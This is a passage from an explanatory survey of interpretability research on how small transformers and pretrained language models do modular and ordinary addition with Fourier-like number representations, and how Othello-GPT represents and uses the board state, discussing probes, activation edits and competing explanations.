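McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and MLP networks with one to four layers. In the first layer of every kind of network, the input to most neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved perfect accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Unlike the other networks, single-layer MLP networks that receive the numbers directly, without learned embeddings, use every available frequency instead of a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

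The plan doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, so it covers both the clock and pizza algorithms but predicts less than either. Predicting which sums a network will answer least confidently still requires the pizza algorithm's extra factor.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that even the networks known as clocks do not use the clock algorithm. They downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two algorithms, and examined the inputs to neurons that share a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, every pair with the same sum would land on the same point at the edge of a circle. Instead, both networks produced a filled disc, as averaging the two numbers would. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each case. Moisescu-Pareja and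 colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence against attention finishing the addition before the MLP layer begins, but the two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them partly by their outputs, using a score from 0 to 1 that is low when a network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the supposed clock network scored 0.85. Two networks can start from the same disc and differ in how well they correct for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

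The evidence for the clock's last two steps also still holds, since Nanda and colleagues measured those steps directly in the output weights and logits. Their description of most neurons as second-degree polynomials conflicts less with the two later papers than it seems to, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while the later papers fitted the inputs. ReLU can turn a sum of simple waves into products.

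### Multiplication in disguise

Small transformers also grok multiplication modulo P, but earlier researchers who looked for key frequencies found every frequency in use, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, shows that a clear pattern appears once the numbers are reordered.

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The powers of 3 modulo 113 run through every number from 1 to 112 before repeating, so each of these numbers is 3 raised to some exponent, which is its discrete logarithm. For example, 9 = 3² and 27 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. If a = 3^α and b = 3^β, then

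a × b = 3^(α+β) (mod 113)

where the exponents add modulo 112. A network that places each number on a circle according to its exponent can therefore multiply by using the addition algorithm.

Nguyen copied Nanda and colleagues' architecture and training settings and changed only the task. The network memorised the training pairs by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their ordinary order, no frequency stood out, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by exponent, four key frequencies appeared (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons were each tuned to a single frequency. Frequency 56 alternates between two values, so it indicates whether the exponent is even or odd. The even and odd exponents are exact cosets, which exist here because 112, unlike 113, is not prime.

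The periodic structure is strong evidence that the network represents numbers by their exponents. The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. Nanda and colleagues deleted the key frequencies in the addition network to see whether it depends on them, but Nguyen did not run this test. The same kind of structure appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of the random seeds tried with 113. What the networks learned in the rest is unknown.

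## Addition in pretrained language models

A language model that completes "100+50=" has to produce the full sum, 150, rather than a remainder such as 37. The small network could do the whole task with circles because modular addition only needs a remainder. In ordinary addition, a circle with period 10 gives the last digit of a sum but not its size. If a pretrained model adds with circles, it must also represent the answer's approximate size.

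### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then converted the residual stream after every layer into logits to see what the model would have answered there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

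The logits that individual layers contributed were mostly waves. Slow waves raised every number in the neighbourhood of 108. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised every number with the right remainder, for example all the even ones. Only 108 is favoured by both. To check that the model needs these waves, the researchers filtered out either the slow ones (periods longer than about 10) or the fast ones and measured accuracy:

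| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers supply the size of the answer, and the attention layers supply most of the remainder, with some help from the MLP layers. The errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 and kept the last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. (Anthropic researchers later described a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.)

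The fast waves come from pretraining. GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on the same sums had none. It reached only 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained from scratch reached 53.95%. When Zhou and colleagues started it with pretrained number embeddings and random values for all other weights, it reached 100% after training with each of five random seeds.

Fine-tuning could have changed how GPT-2 XL adds, so the researchers also examined GPT-J and Phi-2, which they only prompted with a few solved examples, and found similar waves. They could see only the answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Between 87% and 100% of those models' errors were multiples of 10. Getting the remainder right but the size wrong would produce such errors, but so would an ordinary carrying mistake.

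### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any fine-tuning: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The proposal is that the residual stream at the token for a number a has the form

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

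where C is a matrix fitted by regression. The first entry is a straight line and the others are four circles. A line and one circle together make a helix, which climbs as it turns, and the paper uses the same word for the version with four. The numbers 37 and 47 sit at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The line and the slow circle tell them apart.

To test the formula, the researchers patched the fitted value for a different number into GPT-J at the first number of a sum and measured how far the logit of the new answer rose. They compared the helix with the actual stored value, with the circles alone, with the nine directions in which the stored values vary most (principal components), and with a ninth-degree polynomial. These are the results at each fit's best layer:

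| Task | Actual value | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix does better than the principal components for addition and subtraction. It does worse for multiplication and division, so the model must store something about numbers that the helix formula leaves out. The helix still worked on numbers excluded from the regression, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the fit's flexibility alone doesn't explain the results.

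Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model uses circles as well as a line to represent numbers because the line isn't precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers up to 100, adding along it was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A little noise turns 57 into 58 on a line, where they are neighbours, but is less likely to do so on the circle with period 2, where they are on opposite sides.

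### From the operands to the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the computation in GPT-J:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total contribution, and eleven of those twenty do the copying in step 2. The outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 look more and more like a helix for the sum. These layers affect the answer mainly through later layers, while MLP layers from 19 on affect it mostly directly. In some layers, patching in the nine-term helix for a + b at the last token worked better than patching in 27 principal components.

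The paper calls this the clock algorithm, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The evidence covers the inputs and outputs of step 3, but not how the model computes one from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. The pizza algorithm also begins and ends with circles, and even in small networks it is disputed whether trained models ever use the clock algorithm. The representation and the idea of an intermediate sum stored on circles have carried over from the toy model, but the multiplication that defines the clock algorithm hasn't been found.

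In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explains less than in the other two models. The researchers suspect this is because Llama's MLP layers are gated. Each neuron in a gated layer multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which may allow other ways of adding.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a quite different account of nearly the same models. It covers Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, focusing on Llama-3 8B. Its circuit for the four basic operations contains most MLP layers and very few attention heads, and has a faithfulness of 96%. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, are enough.

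Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. For "226−68=", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another may respond because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the logit of 158, and these increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

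Deleting all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Deleting neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not.

Much of this is compatible with the helix. The condition "the first number is even" repeats with period 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons repeat with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could depend on the slowly varying parts of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call them a partial view. They describe what single neurons do with the vectors that layers pass to each other, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors themselves.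 The small network for modular addition also looks like a collection of simple neurons when they are examined one by one, and its formula appears only when their outputs are added together.

The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons carry out an ordered procedure. In the helix account, the model first builds a representation of a + b and then reads the answer from it. In the other account, an unordered collection of rules promotes different answers, and the combined result isn't guaranteed to be correct for every pair of numbers.

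Neither account predicts the models' mistakes very well, so the mistakes don't help much in deciding between them. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer heuristics to apply to failed prompts, but found that more did. The heuristics did push slightly less towards the right answer on those prompts, as one would expect when the model gets them wrong. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected failures to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits summed to more than 10. They now attribute these errors to the last step, where the logits have a strong period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly.

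Other models make different mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, against 44.4% by chance. This could happen if the model stores parity separately from the exact digit. But Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance, even though Llama models also have number representations with period 2. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so the parity explanation remains a guess.

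### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and converting 14 to February. It doesn't rotate halfway round the circle on which it represents the months, which is the method one would guess from the result for modular addition.

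The two explanations make different predictions. A model that rotated around a circle of twelve months could not distinguish 9 from 21, because they are the same point on the circle. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the part of the residual stream that carries the result around layer 18, then copied it from month questions into ordinary sums. Copying from "six months after August" made the model answer 14. Copying from questions whose answer is September gave different numbers depending on whether the sum was 9 or 21. The copying worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never made the model output a month.

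Copying in the other direction also worked. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February, and the model converted sums to the expected month about as accurately as it normally answers month questions. Accuracy was lower for weekdays and hours, but at least 40%.

The timing is also consistent with this. At the last token, the month and the number of months to add are separate until the MLP in layer 18, and the result appears right after it. A circle for the resulting month appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition is done.

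Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, 0.2% of the layer, that write to the part of the residual stream where the sum appears. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 include every neuron important for months and weekdays, and all but one of those important for hours. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and no group has a period of 12, 7 or 24, which would match the cycles of months, weekdays and hours.

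These neurons may also supply part of the missing step. In month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 read a different quantity through each of their two inputs, and the gate multiplies the two, giving the kind of product that rotation needs. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both inputs.

This is better evidence for an intermediate sum than the helix fits alone, because a sum computed for one task can be used in another. It also counts against a purely unordered bag of heuristics, at least in this model. The addition takes place in a different set of directions from the month circle, with different periods, although the circle is real and rotation around it would have been a plausible explanation. We can't tell from the shape of a representation which computation uses it, or whether a given computation does.

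The study covers one model and does not explain how it converts 14 to February, a step where many errors seem to arise. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the result into a sum still produced the right total (here 30) in 63% of cases. Steering the model by moving its activations around the base-10 circles also required ten times their normal strength, which suggests that later layers use other information as well.

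### Four tests for a shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a procedure in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They studied addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark and asked four questions about each quantity, such as the sum, a carry or the last digit of the answer:

- Can one read the quantity from the activations?
- Do the activations form a particular shape?
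- Does the shape belong to this quantity, or does it come from a related one?
- Does the model's output depend on it?

Each case is one quantity in one model, task and layer, with the data prepared in one of three ways. The third test could be run on 1,330 cases, and only 46 of those passed all four tests.

That number is weaker evidence against the helix than it seems. The first test was easy, and 89% of cases passed it without any preparation of the data. Most of the failures came from the third test, which checked whether a shape belonged to the quantity itself or was inherited from related quantities. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for that digit might only be a by-product of how the model represents 21. Kumar and colleagues deleted the directions that represent related quantities and fitted the shape again. They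 counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it became stronger, so a shape that the deletion left unchanged would have failed. By this rule, 81% of shapes were inherited, including every shape for an answer digit or a carry.

Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones (42% of cases versus 41%), so a shape can fail the third test and still take part in the computation. The combined count falls to 103 if a shape must be both owned and causally active, and to 46 under the strictest standard of evidence for the shape. The researchers call the total conservative.

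They also examined only the final "=" token, so the result doesn't show whether there are helices at the operand tokens. At the "=" token, the preferred shape was usually a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. The helix it outperformed had only one period, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four.

### Why different models arrive at the same periods

Nearly all language models represent numbers with the same frequencies, whereas the frequencies in networks trained only on modular addition are more or less random. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies, which was not true of the embeddings of randomly chosen word pieces. When numbers appeared in ordinary sentences about medicine,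 cooking or dates, probes based on sine waves could also recover them from most layers, usually with over 90% accuracy.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Convergent Evolution* where the shared periods come from. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in other kinds of language model and in older word vectors. They also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Presumably people write round numbers more often, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10.

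A peak can therefore be present without the model having learned anything useful about last digits. A simple case from the paper's proof makes this clear. Write each number from 0 to 99 as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = r + Bm

If B is 0.01, 37 sits at 7.03, next to 27 and 47, and the last digit is easy to read. If B is 10, e(n) is just n, and numbers with the same last digit are scattered along the whole line. The average position for each last digit follows the same pattern in both cases, so the peak at period 10 is equally high, but a linear probe can hardly tell the last digits apart when B is 10.

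To find out what makes the digits readable, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of text, altered in various ways. They scored a linear probe for the last digit from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Every model in this table had peaks at 2, 5 and 10:

| Model and training text | Probe score for last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85.4 |
| Transformer, at most eight numbers per passage | 77.2 |
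| Transformer, one number per passage | 45.0 |
| Transformer, passages of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Transformer, numbers replaced at random | About 0 |
| LSTM (an older design), ordinary text | About 0 |

The peaks depend only on how often each number appears, while readable digits require information about which words and other numbers appear nearby. Whether the digits are readable also depends on the model's design and, to a lesser extent, the optimizer. Accuracy in reading remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance throughout.

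Models trained only on addition also learned readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer cut long numbers into groups of three digits, because each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000. They did not learn these remainders when the sums fit in one token, and the features varied with the seed. In base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. The periods in language models thus come from decimal notation, so finding the same periods in different models is weak evidence that they share an algorithm.

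### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

The small network memorised its training examples first and found the general solution thousands of epochs later. Pretraining offers less opportunity for this delay because a language model sees most of its text about once. There is also no held-out set of examples from the same task to compare with. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining. The grokking finding with the best support outside toy models is that an internal mechanism forms before performance improves. They cite two studies that found this, one on syntax and one on recalling facts.

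In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, and measured generalisation on benchmarks for mathematics, code and question answering. They report "local" grokking, in which the model memorises one group of training texts and its performance on related benchmark questions jumps later, rather than a single moment at which the whole model grokked. Meanwhile, the routes that texts took through the model's experts became more alike, even for texts whose loss had stopped falling.

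The jumps are less impressive than they look, because the researchers sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently right, so each group's accuracy had to rise at that checkpoint. They likewise sorted training texts by when the model's loss on them settled. The delay between the two still needs explaining, but it depends on how they matched texts with questions. They also acknowledge that a model can accurately predict text it hasn't yet seen, so low loss on a text needn't mean memorisation. The change in routing doesn't have these problems, but many things change steadily during training, and ten checkpoints are too few to show that the routing change drives generalisation.

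Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two more objections to the OLMoE study. It fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone, and it had no validation set. They tried to supply one in their own study, which trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether these preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They separated test sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not. For five grammatical rules, the models reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second. Random splits of the same size rarely produced such a delay.

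This design is cleaner, but the effect is fairly modest. The researchers kept only rules that the models learned neither too early nor too late, and dropped a sixth rule that showed no delay. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation. A phrase counted as seen if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 training steps studied, even after the model had got the sentence right.

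The evidence suggests that pretrained language models learn arithmetic gradually. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from the first checkpoint at which it could add reasonably well. The final heuristics accumulated steadily, explained most of the performance early on, and did not replace an earlier mechanism, though the analysis may have missed a switch before that checkpoint. Fu and colleagues found that the Fourier peaks and the readability of the digits both rose smoothly throughout pretraining. When they trained the same kind of transformer only on short sums, repeated about 1,000 times, it grokked with one random seed and never generalised with another. Whether a model groks therefore seems to depend more on the training data and repetition than on the architecture.

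Even convincing evidence of delayed generalization would not show which mechanism a model uses. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers trained to answer questions that require combining two facts. One had a classic grokking curve but did not compute the intermediate fact on the way to its answer, and it was worse at using new knowledge than the models that did.

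## The board state inside a model trained on Othello moves

Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves, then looked inside it for a representation of the board. The lists leave out the board, which is the most useful information, whereas the prompts in the arithmetic tasks contain the numbers the model needs. Researchers say that a model has a world model if it represents the situation behind its data and uses that representation to make predictions.

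Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

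One move in Othello can flip discs in several directions, and a disc can flip many times during a game. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of each disc. Whether a move is legal depends on those colours, so a model that predicts legal moves would benefit from tracking them.

Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT has the same design as GPT-2 and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the training set-up indicates that B4 is next to C4, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

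On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Some positions from the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the model was never trained on the excluded move sequences.

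### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which score each option with a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer. The error rate of probes with one hidden layer fell from 11.3% after the model's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. These probes were wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, and their lowest error rate on the championship model was 9.4%.

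To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a partial game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe read that disc as black. They did this at the latest move, in layer 4 and again in every later layer, because each layer also draws on information that the previous edits left unchanged. They then took the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed.

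The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used altered boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This result is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, which can't show that the model uses the board. Random damage to the activations would also change the predictions, but it would be very unlikely to make them match the legal moves on the altered board. The unreachable boards also rule out recall of how similar games continued, since no game leads to them.

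The experiment did not show how the model stores the board. Gradient descent through a flexible probe can also find an edit that changes the model's output through a path the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues later demonstrated this problem in GPT-2 small.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they labeled discs as black or white. The model instead stores whether a disc belongs to the player who moves next ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

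Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White replies with C4, which traps the disc on D4 and turns it white.

| Square | After C5 (White moves next) | After C4 (Black moves next) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | empty | white, yours |
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
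| E5 | black, yours | black, mine |

White's move flips D4 from black to white, but D4 is still "yours" because Black moves next. C5, D5 and E5 stay black and change from "yours" to "mine" for the same reason.

A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black moves next, or if it is "yours" and White moves next. This is an exclusive-or, which a weighted sum can't compute but a probe with a hidden layer can. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored between 77% and 80%, which fits this explanation. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time.

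With the new labels, linear probes are almost perfectly accurate. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own model of the same size and measured the accuracies in the last row below (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). Nanda and colleagues found nearly identical accuracies in the original model, with a peak of 99.6%.

| Probe accuracy (%) after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
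|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Hidden layer, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

A linear probe also makes the board much easier to edit. Each label for each square has its own direction v in the residual stream, so Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" with a single addition in each layer:

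new activation = x + αv

where x is the original activation, v is the direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the strength. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiment this way and also tried erasing discs by adding the direction for "empty".

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

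These results strengthen Li and colleagues' main finding, because the edit no longer depends on a flexible probe. They also show that a probe can fail because the researchers chose the wrong categories. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than colours because they make the conditions for a legal move the same for both players.

### A readable board that the model doesn't use

Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller models. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read its board representation about as well as after the first layer of the eight-layer model. But editing the board representation in the one-layer models did not change their predictions in the expected way. A model with four layers and one head did use its board representation, much as the eight-layer model did. *Revisiting the Othello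 World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) covers larger language models, such as LLaMA-2.

The failure in the one-layer models is not very surprising, because a probe reads a layer's output and only the unembedding comes after that. The unembedding adds up contributions to each move's score but can't check whether several squares form a line. A similar limit may explain why, in the eight-layer model, edits to a single layer worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probes are nearly perfect there. By that point the model has probably already computed which moves are legal.

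### How the model works out the board

An occupied square never becomes empty again, so empty squares are easy to identify. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy information to the current token position about which squares players have used. A linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before these heads and 98.9% of the time immediately after them.

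Working out which player owns each disc is harder. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer would need a layer for each move to do the same, and games can last 60 moves while Othello-GPT has eight layers. It has to work out the board afresh at each move in the sequence, although it can use partial results from earlier moves.

Some of the heads help separate the two players by attending either to every move by the player who moves next or to every move by the opponent, which produces a striped attention pattern. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 do one or the other. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the direction for one of these discs, the model's predictions mostly matched a board on which that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors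 fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

At least some of the updating is very local. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second-layer neuron that earlier researchers had found. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This is often right, because the move to A4 must have trapped something and the discs next to it in that line are likely candidates. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4. If A4 trapped discs along a diagonal instead, the rule can give the wrong answer, and other parts of the model have to correct it.

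### From the board to legal moves

After C5 and C4 in the example above, Black can play D3 because D3 is empty, D4 is "yours" and D5 is "mine". Li and colleagues tested whether the model relies on such lines by editing one square at a time and measuring how much the probability of its top move changed. In the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, as expected if it had learned something about which moves are good.

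Individual neurons detect some of these lines. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about a model of this kind, describes a neuron that is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine". The neuron then raises the score for F2.

Singh and colleagues looked for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is F3 yours?", and these trees were limited to four in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons harmed its predictions much more, especially in the sixth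 and seventh layers.

Singh and colleagues also ran a more specific test, using the fact that different lines can make the same move legal. In the example, a move at E3 traps E4 along one line and D4 along another. For each square, they chose a diagonal pattern and a row or column pattern that each make a move there legal. They set to zero the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, and compared positions where that pattern was present with positions where only the other one was.

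| Effect on the legal move | Neurons' own pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The neurons matter more for the pattern their rules describe, which supports the explanation. The abstract reports a roughly five- to tenfold difference, but this holds only for squares outside the central 4 × 4 block and only for large drops in probability. In more than 70% of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without these neurons, so other mechanisms must also support the move.

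The trees also leave more than half of the sixth layer's neurons unexplained. Some of those neurons may follow rules too long for a tree with four questions, such as a rule for a move that traps three discs in a line, which depends on five squares. Others may contribute to computations spread across many neurons, which analyzing them one at a time would not reveal.

### A coherent board or many local rules?

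Some researchers take these neurons as evidence that Othello-GPT has a collection of rules of thumb, each applying to a few squares, rather than a coherent world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this "bags of heuristics" interpretation along with a similar one that Nikankin and colleagues proposed for arithmetic.

The neurons that detect legal moves are weak evidence for this objection. Even a program with a perfect copy of the board has to check each empty square for lines that would make a move legal, so we would expect it to have many rules tied to particular squares. These rules also take the board as their input, because they depend on which discs are "mine" and "yours". The objection is stronger for how the model works out the board. The neuron that responds to A4 is sometimes wrong, whereas a proper procedure for flipping discs would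 check each line. However, Singh and colleagues note that their trees can't describe the more general circuits for updating ownership that other researchers have found. So the evidence doesn't show that the model relies only on local rules.

The model's representations of the 64 squares are also related to one another. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each label ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, which learn each of the 192 combinations separately. The model therefore represents "mine" in a related way on different squares. The vectors for the squares also reflected the board's rows and columns. Editing several squares at once left almost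 no errors, but they tried many edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, moves delete the trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions from probes trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the model's internal board in this variant as directions from the variant's own probes. When a model learned ordinary Othello with both normal and scrambled names for the squares, the two sets of activations differed by little more than a rotation. A model that had learned only separate rules for each list of moves would have no obvious reason to share a board representation between games.

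The model doesn't seem to keep a second copy of the board. Singh and colleagues deleted the directions that their probes read and trained new probes, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. (Always answering "empty" would probably do better than 33%, so the exact figure may depend on how they trained or scored the probes.)

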